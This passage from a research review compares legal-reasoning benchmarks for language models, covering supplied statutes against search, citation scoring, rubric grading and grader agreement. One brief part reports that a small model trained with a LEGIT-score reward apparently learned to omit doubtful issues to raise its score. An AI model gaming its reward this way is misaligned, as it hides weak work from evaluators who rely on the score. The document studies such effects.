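These models never called the search tool, so the search condition was effectively a second closed-book test for them, and bad search results can't explain why their scores fell. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the five models that lost points here and were also tested on the full set of 1,670 cases lost points there too. The prompt is the more likely cause. It is longer and more confusing when it describes a tool, and it includes an instruction to copy the identifiers of retrieved sections, which a model that has retrieved nothing can't follow.

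Akarajaradwong and colleagues also used the three conditions to find out what models had learned from extra training on Thai or legal text. The table shows the five larger models whose base models they could also test. Each figure is the change in score from the base model.

| Model with extra training | Closed-book | Search | Supplied-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | +0.51 | +0.83 | +0.82 |
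| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | −0.17 | +0.63 | +0.59 |

After legal training, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searches more than its base model and makes better use of the law available to it, but it recalls no more Thai law from memory. A closed-book test alone would have suggested that the training had failed.

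OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool, whereas its base model searched 2.9 times per case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues emphasise this change, but it can't fully explain the model's worse results, because the model fell even further behind its base when it was given the court's sections and didn't need to search. The training seems to have also damaged its ability to work from a supplied text.

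### What remains when the law is in the prompt

Given the statutory sections the court used, the 13 proprietary models scored between 5.36 and 8.04 and the 20 open-weight models between 1.90 and 6.38. The proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%. The models didn't have to find the law themselves, so their errors can't have come from failing to find it.

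Averaging the leaderboard scores within each group shows how little the missing text explains.

| Group | Closed-book | Search | Supplied-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 open-weight models | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Difference | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Giving every model the same sections of the statute removed only about a tenth of the gap between the open-weight models and the others, which suggests that lacking the law was not the main reason the open-weight models were behind. The search tool widened the gap slightly because several of the weaker models didn't use it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, higher than 26 of the other 32 models scored when they were given the court's own sections.

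Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore conclude that the main remaining weakness is applying the law to the facts, as with the empty list of heirs in the lump-sum case.

The conclusion is broadly sound, but "application" covers several things here. The prompt contains only statutes, while the court may also have relied on its own earlier decisions or on a ministerial regulation. A model that remembers those has an advantage unrelated to reasoning from the supplied text. Some of the lost points must come from weak Thai or muddled writing, especially in the smallest models. No grader gives full marks to every good answer, so 10 is not a realistic target. The court's selection of sections also gives models a hint, which biases the results in the other direction. Models would probably apply the law less well if the right sections were mixed with wrong ones.

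Results by field show the same pattern. For the 13 open-weight models tested on the full benchmark, the average score in family and succession cases was 2.02 from memory and 3.99 with the sections supplied. In disputes about public employees, it rose from 1.81 to 2.97. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of administrative cases to the many acts, decrees and regulations outside the main codes. That would make the law hard to find, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the two fields grew from 0.2 points to 1.0 when the models were given the sections.

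### Why supplied text is not a strict ceiling

Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat a model's score when given the court's sections as the most it could achieve with a perfect search. Yet two models scored slightly higher when they searched for themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 7.68 with search and 7.62 with the court's sections, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.39 and 6.38. Both models answered each case only once, so chance could easily account for the differences.

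Search could also really do better, because it may turn up a definition, an exception or a competing rule that the court's list leaves out, such as the inheritance provisions in the lump-sum case. Searching also gives the model several chances to reconsider the question, whereas a model with the sections in its prompt may start writing at once.

For the same reasons, a small gap doesn't prove that a model searched well. GPT-6.1 Terra has a gap of only 0.07, but its score is low even with the text supplied, at 6.21. A model can also have a small gap without finding exactly the sections the court cited. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 88% of the court's sections when it searched, along with many others, and could have filled in some of the rest from memory.

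### Comparisons built on other material

Other researchers have also varied what law they give the model, using different kinds of questions. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses practice cases for the German state examination in public law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) had law professors and other faculty members grade the answers. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Lucia Zheng and colleagues) introduces two sets of questions, Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA. The table lists these alongside the Canadian scenarios in GRACE and the lawyer-built matters in LegalReasonBench.

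| Study | Made from | What changes | Same questions each time? | How answers are graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Court judgments | No law, search tool, court's sections | Yes | Model judges |
| Zubaer and colleagues | Practice exam cases | No law, search results, the solution's provisions | Yes | Model judges |
| Choi and colleagues | Past bar exam questions | With and without statutes | Yes | Legal experts |
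| Bar Exam QA | Bar exam questions | Quality of the search | Yes | Answer key |
| Housing Statute QA | Yes-or-no questions on housing statutes | Quality of the search | Yes | Answer key |
| Xu and colleagues | Scenarios generated from statutes | With and without the act | Yes | Likeness to another model's answer, and a check of quotations |
| micro1 | Matters built by lawyers | Law in the file, or web research | No | Model judges |

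Only the Thai benchmark in this table starts from court judgments. The others can show whether its pattern holds more widely, but their scores are on different scales and can't be compared point for point.

### German legal opinions

The German exam asks for a complete legal opinion, which analyzes every issue in the case in steps much like those of IRAC. In Zubaer and colleagues' 81 cases, the facts average 924 words and mention about four provisions. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 provisions. A model without the statutes must therefore work out nearly all the relevant law itself.

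Thirty-two models wrote opinions from memory and scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.1, and no other model passed 44. The researchers then gave seven open-weight models the results of eight search methods. In a separate run, the prompt contained the text of 91% of the provisions that the reference solution cites. The top two models were not among the seven, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have gained.

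Supplying the right provisions raised all seven models' scores, by between 2.2 and 5.9 points and by 4.0 on average. Search helped less. The best search method found almost three times as many of the solution's provisions as the worst one that supplied the same number of passages, but no model gained more than 4.1 points from any method. Three of the seven models had no statistically significant gain from any of the eight search methods.

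Both the German and the Thai tests included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, so their results can be roughly compared. The Thai scores below are multiplied by ten. The German search score is each model's best across the eight methods, which makes search look slightly better than it is.

| Model and test | No law | Search | Exact provisions | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Thai | 39.2 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 22.7 |
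| DeepSeek V4 Flash, German | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Thai | 36.6 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, German | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 5.4 |

The same models benefited far more from Thai statutes than from German ones, perhaps partly because the tasks differ in form. A Thai question depends on a handful of sections, and finding the right one can determine the verdict. A German opinion has dozens of steps, and knowing what a provision says helps only with the steps that depend on it. The models also had to identify those steps themselves, whereas the Thai questions direct them to particular points.

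The search also worked differently. A model in the Thai test could look at its results and search again. In the German test, another model wrote three to five queries for each case in advance, and the model writing the opinion received the results but could not search again. With the simplest method and ten passages, the search found 3.5% of the provisions in the solutions. Zubaer and colleagues suggest that statutes are hard to find from a description of a dispute because the facts raise legal doctrines that the statutes seldom name. They found such doctrinal terms in 0.39% of statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions. Having a model name likely provisions from memory and then looking up their text worked better.

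Poor search results can also lower a model's score. Mistral Small 3.2 lost 2.5 points with the simplest search but gained 3.2 when it received the right provisions.

In one of the German experiments, Zubaer and colleagues gave three models the names of the provisions in the solution but not their wording. Scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, whereas the full text had added between 4.1 and 5.9. For these models, then, the benefit came from reading the law and not from the hint about which provisions the solution used. The result also makes it less likely that the gain came from the prompts' instructions, which differed somewhat when the statutes were included. But a list of about 50 provisions is a weaker hint than a list of three, so the experiment is worth repeating on the Thai cases, where the choice of statute can decide the answer.

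In the German results, the models that did best at reciting provisions from memory, a separate task, also tended to write the best opinions. The rank correlation was 0.92 across the 32 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.75 after allowing for general ability. Supplying the text of the provisions did not help weaker models catch up, and the spread among the seven models grew slightly. Good recall may be a sign that a model has absorbed a lot of German legal writing, including how lawyers use the provisions, which the text of the statute alone doesn't provide.

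### The Japanese bar exam

Choi and colleagues' study is much smaller, but human experts graded the answers. Three models from 2024 and 2025 answered 21 questions from the writing part of the exam, covering seven subjects. Each model answered first with the question alone, then with sample answers from earlier exams, and finally with both the samples and the relevant statutes. One of the researchers chose the statutes using other people's answers as a guide, so here too the selection gave the models a hint. The scores are out of 100.

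| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

The statutes clearly helped Claude 3 Opus and made almost no difference to the other two. Even for Claude, they helped less than the sample answers, which show what a good answer looks like but contain no law chosen for the question. With the statutes, Claude gained 15 points in commercial law and 12 in administrative law, but lost one in constitutional law. These figures are only suggestive, because each is based on three answers and a single grader.

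The experts' comments are more informative than the averages. When the model had only the samples, the experts complained of missing or wrong statutes in 11 of the 32 answers they commented on. With the statutes, they did so in 6 of 36. Complaints that an answer applied the law weakly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. Supplying the law reduced errors about which law to use but left most errors in applying it. The Thai scores also suggest this.

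### Short questions with better search

Bar Exam QA has four options per question and Housing Statute QA has two, so both are much narrower tasks than writing an opinion. Zheng and colleagues expanded each question with structured legal reasoning before searching for relevant passages, which helped several search systems find more of the right material. But according to Zubaer and colleagues, the models' answers did not consistently become more accurate.

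That agrees with the German finding that better search does not guarantee better answers. A few more relevant passages are also much weaker help than the expert-selected precedents that sharply raised scores in the Korean test by Oh and colleagues.

### Quoting a statute that is no longer there

GRACE instead tests whether a model quotes the law faithfully. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on generated questions, each paired with the text of the relevant Canadian act. They then tested the original model and the trained version, CLeAR-4B, on 195 questions about acts not in the training set. A program searched the act for each quotation and counted any it could not trace as unsupported.

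| Model | Act supplied? | Quotations | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLeAR-4B | Yes | 344 | 19.5% |
| CLeAR-4B | No | 273 | 83.2% |
| Original Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57 | 21.1% |
| Original Qwen3-4B | No | 184 | 96.7% |

When the model was given the act, training made it quote six times as often, and the quotations were about as reliable as before. Without the act, the trained model still quoted, but most of its quotations were wrong. Training had taught it to include quotations in its answers, but not to leave them out when it had no source text.

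The training can't be blamed for the whole 83%, since the original model's rate was even higher. But the trained model produced more unsupported quotations in total, about 227 against 178, because it quoted more often. The finding also comes from a very small model, and a faithful quotation can still come from a provision that doesn't decide the question. Xu and colleagues measured the rest of the answer by its similarity to one written by a larger model, which doesn't test legal correctness.

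Training in one condition may not carry over to another. Anyone choosing a model trained to answer with the statute therefore needs to test it separately without the statute.

### Research on the open web

micro1 reports the largest cost of having to find the law. In LegalReasonBench, all eight models in the original evaluation earned 26 to 38 percentage points less for stating the rule in matters that required web research than in matters that came with the law, and 11 to 24 points less for applying it. Claude Fable 5.1 was among them, and on the Thai leaderboard it lost only 0.26 points out of 10 by having to search for itself.

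The two results are compatible, because success with the Thai tool is little evidence of success at legal research on the web. The tool searches a complete and tidy collection of statutes, already filtered by date. A lawyer working on the web has to find the right source among many, check that it is current and decide whether a court's earlier ruling controls the case.

The two groups contain different matters, so some of micro1's drop may have nothing to do with research. Testing the models again on the same matters, with the governing law added to the file, would show how much of the drop is due to research.

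micro1 found that models misapplied the governing law even in matters where the file contained it. Across the whole benchmark, all eight models earned a larger share of the available points for spotting issues than for applying the law, with gaps of 7 to 25 percentage points. The models that searched most scored no better than those that searched least.

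## Right answers with the wrong law cited

Benchmarks that grade both answers and citations usually report an average for each. These averages can't show how often a right answer comes with the wrong law, or a wrong answer with the right law. A grader has to record both results for every answer to measure that, which gives four possible outcomes. In the lump-sum case, the governing provision (the one that decides the question) is section 77 quater of the Social Security Act.

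| Answer | Governing provision cited | Governing provision missed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The sister gets nothing, because section 77 quater leaves her off its list of heirs | The sister gets nothing, because state benefits never pass to relatives |
| Wrong | The sister gets the money, because section 77 quater makes her an "eligible heir" | The sister gets the money, because she inherits under the Civil and Commercial Code |

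A benchmark that grades only the verdict gives full marks to both answers in the top row, while grading only the citation gives full marks to both answers in the "cited" column, including the one that misreads the section.

### Citations nobody asked for

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, counted all four outcomes on 238 four-option multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar examinations, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Liao took the correct answers and governing provisions from two commercial solution manuals and checked the provisions against the government's database of laws.

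Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6 Flash each answered every question five times, closed-book. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention citations, but the models cited a statute article in 71% to 96% of their civil-law answers. A program compared the citations with the governing provision and passed any answer that cited it, even if the answer also cited other provisions.

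Depending on the model, 24.0% to 42.4% of answers to the criminal law questions were right but did not cite the governing provision, and another 15.2% to 21.7% were wrong but cited it. The table gives the full results for Qwen3.6 Flash on these questions, as percentages of its 600 answers.

| Provisions cited | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Governing provision only | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Governing provision and others | 38.8 | 18.8 |
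| Total that cited it | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| Other provisions only | 21.8 | 9.7 |
| None | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Total that missed it | 24.0 | 10.2 |

Qwen answered 68.8% of the questions correctly, the score an ordinary benchmark would report. Only 44.8% of its answers were correct and cited the governing provision, and most of those also cited other provisions. Qwen still had the lowest share of correct answers that missed the provision, and almost all of those cited some other law. Gemma's share was 42.4%, including 15.3 points from correct answers that cited no law.

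The same figures show how often each model cited the governing provision when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Model, criminal law | Answers right (%) | Cited it when right (%) | Cited it when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 | 34 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5 | 39 | 36 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 68.8 | 65 | 67 |

These models' answers were hardly more likely to be right when they cited the right article. This may be because the facts of a criminal question often make the offence, and therefore its article, easy to identify, while it is harder to decide whether the offence was complete or excused.

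In civil law, wrong answers that cited the governing provision were rarer (2.7% to 12.1%), and right answers that missed it were more common (32.7% to 63.1%). On one question the governing provision was Article 1146 of the Civil Code, which lets heirs reclaim an inheritance when someone has infringed their right to it. Gemma chose the right option all five times but never cited Article 1146. It cited three other articles each time, and seven of the ten possible pairs of answers had no article in common. If a particular article had led the model to its answer, it would probably have appeared more than once or twice.

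### Letting a model leave the number out

Liao then repeated the civil-law questions, adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the model to reason without giving an article number if it was unsure of the exact one.

| Model | Answers right (%), before | After | Answers naming an article (%), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5 | 42.5 | 79.5 | 5.1 |
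| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1 | 38.0 | 89.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7 | 72.4 | 96.4 | 57.3 |

Three of the models almost stopped naming articles, and their accuracy changed by less than one point, so they evidently didn't need to write an article number to choose an option. When the prompt allowed only a letter and no reasoning, all four models scored within about three points of their usual civil-law accuracy. A reader therefore can't assume that the article cited in an answer is the reason for the answer.

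This doesn't show that the models ignored the law. With the extra sentence, 85.7% of the three models' answers still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Like many lawyers, a model may have learned a rule well enough to use it without having learned its number. Liao therefore makes claims only about what the models write, not about how they produce it.

The experiment also does not show that the models can distinguish their right citations from their wrong ones. Before the change, Llama cited the governing provision in 7.6% of its civil-law answers and GPT-4o-mini in 8.1%. Afterwards, they cited any article at all in only 5.1% and 4.9%. Even if every remaining citation was right, both models had dropped at least a third of their right ones. The permission seems to have worked partly as a request to stop citing. Qwen, which was much better than the others at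 naming provisions when asked, also kept far more of its citations, but Liao does not report how many of those were right.

### How a list of citations gets a score

A pass-or-fail check suits questions with a single governing provision. When a court relied on several, most benchmarks use citation F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are gold, with recall, the share of the gold provisions that the model cites:

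citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The gold provisions in the lump-sum case are sections 77 quater, 77(2) and 24 of the Social Security Act. Suppose a model cites sections 77 quater, 24 and 77 bis, along with two inheritance sections of the Civil and Commercial Code. Section 77 bis is background and doesn't count. That leaves four citations, two of them gold, so precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50, recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, and citation F1 is 0.57.

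The table compares this answer with three others.

| Answer | Citations counted | Gold | Precision | Recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Section 77 quater alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All three gold sections and six others | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No citation | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 (by rule) |

When three sections apply, an answer that cites only one of them gets the same score as an answer that cites all three and six irrelevant ones. A lawyer checking a draft would often prefer the longer list, since it is easier to discard six irrelevant sections than to notice that two are missing. But a long list can also hide the model's failure to identify the section that decides the case.

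Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that every proprietary model had higher recall (0.69 to 0.88) than precision (0.36 to 0.61) in the search condition. Gemma 4 31B had higher precision (0.64) than recall (0.46). Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting alongside F1.

Citation F1 also encourages guessing. Adding a citation raises the expected score whenever its chance of being gold is greater than half the current F1. Suppose the court relied on five provisions and the model has correctly cited three of them and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.75, so a fourth citation raises the expected score if it has a better than 37.5% chance of being gold. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never rises above 50%, so a model that maximised this score would include some citations that it expected to be wrong.

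In *ChJGBench*, where a model drafts the reasoning and order of a Chinese judgment, the prompt conflicts with the scoring. The prompt includes instructions to cite relevant provisions and not to fabricate uncertain ones. The scoring counts only provisions that the reasoning identifies by statute and article number. If the court cited at least one provision and the model cites none, the case scores 0. A model that omits every uncertain citation can therefore get the same score as one that cites only irrelevant law. Liao recommends reporting missing citations separately from wrong ones, which would distinguish these cases without giving credit for omitted citations.

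### Do the results hold beyond multiple choice?

Liao's percentages may overstate the problem in open-ended legal work, because a model given four options can find the right one by ruling out the others or by luck. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4o-mini knew some of the criminal-law answers and guessed the rest at random, lucky guesses would make up 18.5 points of its 44.5% accuracy. That could account for most of the 27.0% of its answers that were right but missed the governing provision. For Gemma, the same calculation gives only 12.0 points, while 42.4% of its answers were right but missed the provision. Ruling out bad options would make guesses succeed more often, so both estimates are low.

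Some of the citations counted as misses could be legally sound, because the manuals supply the provision that most directly applies and another provision may also support the right answer. When Gemma answered civil-law questions correctly but missed the governing provision, 42% of the articles it cited were numbered within 50 of the correct one. Some of these may be related rules, and others may be irrelevant to the question. A lawyer would have to read a sample to find out.

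The models were also far from the strongest available in 2026. Better knowledge of the law seems to reduce the problem. In a separate test, Liao gave the models only the facts and asked for up to three governing provisions. Qwen's right answers to civil-law questions missed the governing provision 23% of the time when it had passed that test, and 64% of the time when it had not.

The Thai benchmark avoids the first of these problems because its answers are free text, so models have no options to rule out. It also includes much stronger models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared answers from the same model in the search condition and found that citation F1 explained 13% of the differences in their scores. On average, answers with an F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points out of 10 higher than answers that cited none of the court's sections.

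Answers with correct citations tend to be better there, unlike in the Taiwanese criminal questions, but citations leave most of the variation in scores unexplained. Citing the court's sections mattered more than avoiding extra ones. Answers that cited all of the court's sections and an even larger number of extra ones still scored 0.45 points above the model's average. Of the extra sections, 78% came from the same act as one of the court's.

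The 13% figure partly reflects the grading method rather than how citations relate to reasoning, because the model judges see the citations and the rubric rewards correct ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the other 87% to reasoning, but some of it must come from differences in case difficulty and inconsistent grading. When they supplied the court's sections, the share fell to 5%. Part of that drop is expected, because most answers then cite nearly the same sections and F1 varies too little to explain much.

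The Thai score also combines the verdict with the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a right verdict comes with the wrong law. It does support scoring citations and answers separately, as do the civil cases in *ChJGBench*. In those cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.23 for citing the court's provisions, against 0.60 for Gemini 3 Pro, but it scored slightly higher for matching the court's reasons, with 0.70 against 0.66. Its low citation score could mean that it cited the wrong provisions or often cited none.

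### A rule applied but not named

All of these scoring methods count a provision as missing if the answer doesn't name it, but a human reader may not. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam in which the examiners disagreed about one answer for this reason.

In the question, the shareholders of an electrical goods company replaced its directors. The company registered the change, but notice of it had not yet appeared in the Royal Gazette, where Thailand publishes official notices. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Can the seller demand the price from the company?

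According to the reference answer, it can. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code generally lets a company rely on a registered change of directors. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for outsiders who act in good faith, and nothing suggested that the seller knew about the change. The candidate reached the right conclusion and discussed good faith, but cited sections 1023 and 66 instead of section 1023/1.

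One examiner gave the answer 1 out of 10, treating the missing section number as decisive. Another gave it 7 because the candidate's analysis implied the exception, and a third gave it 8. Three model judges gave it 5.5 or 6. Under the grading rules, a right answer gets 0 to 1 if its reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is good. The rules don't specify which range applies when the reasoning omits a decisive section number.

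An automatic check would give the same result as the strict examiner. Liao's program treats an article with an added number as separate from the original, so a citation of section 1023 would not count as section 1023/1. The program would classify the answer as right but missing the governing provision, as it would a lucky guess. The answer's citation F1 would be 0.40, because it cited one of the three decisive sections (1022, 1023 and 1023/1) and one other section.

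To decide whether the candidate applied the exception, a grader has to look for a step that only the exception supports. In this case, the step is reasoning that the company must pay because the seller did not know the directors had changed. Using the words "good faith" is not enough, because the candidate could have reached the same conclusion by assuming that a change of directors binds outsiders only after the Gazette publishes it. Under that assumption, the seller wins whether or not it knew of the change, so the answer is missing the rule itself as well as its number.

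A researcher can test this in a language model by changing one fact, so that the seller knew the two men were no longer directors. The company then no longer has to pay under the exception, but it still does under the publication theory. If the model changes its answer, that is evidence that it is applying the good-faith rule, even if it never cites section 1023/1.

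## Grading reasoning against the court's opinion

A program can check a model's citations against a list of sections, while grading its reasoning means comparing its argument with the court's. Researchers do this in four main ways.

| Method | What the grader does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the outcome | Checks whether the model reached the court's result | The reasons, and whether the model guessed |
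| Text overlap | Counts words that the answer shares with the judgment | What the words mean |
| One overall mark | Reads the whole answer and gives it a single number | Where the argument gained or lost marks |
| Rubric | Checks the answer for each item on a list | Good arguments that are not on the list |

Text overlap is the easiest grading method to fool. Suppose the court's answer is "The sister may not receive the lump sum because she is not on the list." A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A model that writes the same sentence but leaves out both uses of "not" gets the answer wrong, yet scores 0.93 out of 1. A correct answer in different words, such as "A sibling is outside the closed class of heirs, so the claim fails", scores only 0.21.

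Automatic scores can be a poor guide to the quality of legal writing. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed the methods for grading written legal answers. On legal summaries, experts' marks correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a common word-overlap score, and at 0.07 with BERTScore. In a study of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

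A grader who gives one overall mark can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but must decide alone how much each part of the argument is worth. Experts differ widely on this. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that runs to 18. When language models do the grading, overall marks also depend on which model gives them, according to Lee and colleagues. Their evidence includes *CourtReasoner* (2025), a study of whether AI agents can reason like judges.

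### Adding up a LEGIT score

A rubric makes the weights explicit. In LEGIT, the Korean benchmark, the rubric is the list of issues in the judgment's issue tree. A model judge decides, for each issue, whether the answer covers it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. With N issues below the main claim, the score out of 10 is:

score = 5 if the order is right + 2 × (issues covered ÷ N) + 3 × (issues covered and decided correctly ÷ N)

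Suppose the insurance dispute has six issues: whether the death was an insured event, whether it was sudden, whether it was fortuitous, whether it was external, whether the person choked, and whether earlier fainting indicates a medical condition. Covering an issue earns 0.33 points, and deciding it as the court did earns another 0.50. The court dismissed the claim because the cause of death was medical.

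| Answer | Order | Issues covered | Decided correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | Right | 6 | 6 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Misses two issues and gets one wrong | Right | 4 | 3 | 5 + 1.33 + 1.50 = 7.83 |
| "Dismissed", with no reasons | Right | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Covers everything but finds that the person choked | Wrong | 6 | 2 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The last answer makes one real mistake, which is to conclude that the person choked. If that were true, it would follow that fainting was not the cause, the cause of death was external, the event was insured and the insurer must pay. The answer loses 7 of the 10 points because of this mistake and scores lower than a bare guess. OpenAI's o3 made the same mistake in this case, misled by a paramedic's report.

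Under German examination law, according to Nagl, an examiner may not penalise a candidate again for later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Lee and colleagues give the order half the points because predicting it is the basic aim of the task. That weighting makes sense for a forecast, but anyone interested in the reasoning should look at the issue scores separately.

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the twelve models tested, with 5.71 out of 10. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so the result shows little about current models. The more lasting finding is that models were much less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all the smaller issues beneath it or got one of them wrong.

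Lee and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, using the LEGIT score as the reward. After training, it got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues. They suggest that it learned to leave out doubtful issues, because a wrong conclusion on one can spoil the conclusions above it. A model can therefore raise its total score while covering fewer issues. Giving the untrained model ten retrieved statutes and precedents raised its score by only about 0.4 points, but improved all three parts of it.

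### The Thai Bar Council scale

The scale used in NitiBench+ combines the verdict with the quality of the reasoning. The grader chooses a cell in this table and then a mark within that cell's range.

| Reasoning | Verdict matches the court's | Verdict differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Some merit | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

An answer with the wrong verdict scores at most 4, but if the reasoning is unusable, even a right verdict scores at most 1, less than a wrong verdict with good reasoning would get.

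The two scoring rules can therefore rank the same answers in opposite order. Suppose one model's answer is that the sister gets nothing because state benefits never pass to relatives, and another's is that she gets the money, based on a careful but mistaken reading of section 77 quater. On the Thai scale, the first answer would probably score 0 or 1 and the second 2 to 4. Under LEGIT's rule, the first would score at least 5 and the second could hardly score higher.

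The Thai scale is closer to what a law teacher would want, but it leaves more to the grader's judgment. It does not define "good" or "unusable", which is why the examiners in the mock bar exam disagreed so widely about the answer on the 20 refrigerators. For NitiBench+, Akarajaradwong and colleagues use three model judges and take the middle mark.

### Better reasoning without better predictions

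Raina and colleagues graded outcomes and reasoning separately. They collected 30 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, published since April 2025, on Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. In such cases the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression and, if so, whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

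OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the Court's account of the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the earlier cases that the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The researchers used three prompts:

- No guidance on how to reason.
- An expert's description of the four steps.
- The Court's official guide to Article 10, from which the model first worked out the steps for itself.

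Three senior law students then compared the assessments with the Court's own. They recorded whether each step was present, rated out of 5 how fully the model had dealt with it, and marked the whole answer for conciseness. Three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the same. The results cover 22 of the cases.

| | No guidance | Expert's steps | Official guide |
|---|---|---|---|
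| Completeness, students | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Completeness, model judges | 3.61 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness, students | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Conciseness, model judges | 3.83 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
| Correct predictions | 18 of 22 (0.82) | 17 of 22 (0.77) | 17 of 22 (0.77) |

The expert's prompt improved the reasoning marks but not the accuracy of the predictions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown its benefit. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 0.77.

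Part of the improvement comes from how the students marked. The expert's prompt describes the same four steps the students were told to look for, so it gave the model much of the mark scheme. According to the students, the model left out the lawfulness step in about 10% of cases when it had no guidance. The official-guide prompt also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the guide does not account for all of its effect.

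Completeness scores averaged 4.27 for correctly predicted cases and 4.20 for wrongly predicted ones, and the correlation between completeness and correctness was only 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning is almost unrelated to whether the prediction is right, but 60 answers are too few to support that conclusion. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, and the uncertainty is even larger because the answers come from only 22 cases. The study does show that accuracy is a poor way to compare prompts when most cases have the same outcome.

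Their close reading of one case, *Tergek v Türkiye*, shows what the marks measure. The case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the conclusion that the interference was unlawful, then moved on without deciding. The Court always decides this point, and finding the interference unlawful would have settled the case.

The model also missed the practical argument behind the Court's decision, which was that prison staff can accept a published book but can't be expected to check piles of photocopies for hidden messages. This argument isn't in any statute, and the researchers describe it as tacit knowledge.

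### What an agreement score measures

If two graders give similar marks, those marks are more likely to reflect the answer than the grader's taste. Most of the studies here measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical marks, observed disagreement can be the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same answer. Expected disagreement is then the average squared difference across all pairs of marks in the set. Alpha is negative when graders differ more than chance would predict.

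Because of the division, alpha depends on how widely the marks are spread. In this invented example, two graders mark four answers.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Observed | Expected | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of very different quality | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 5, 6, 9 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.95 |
| Answers of similar quality | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

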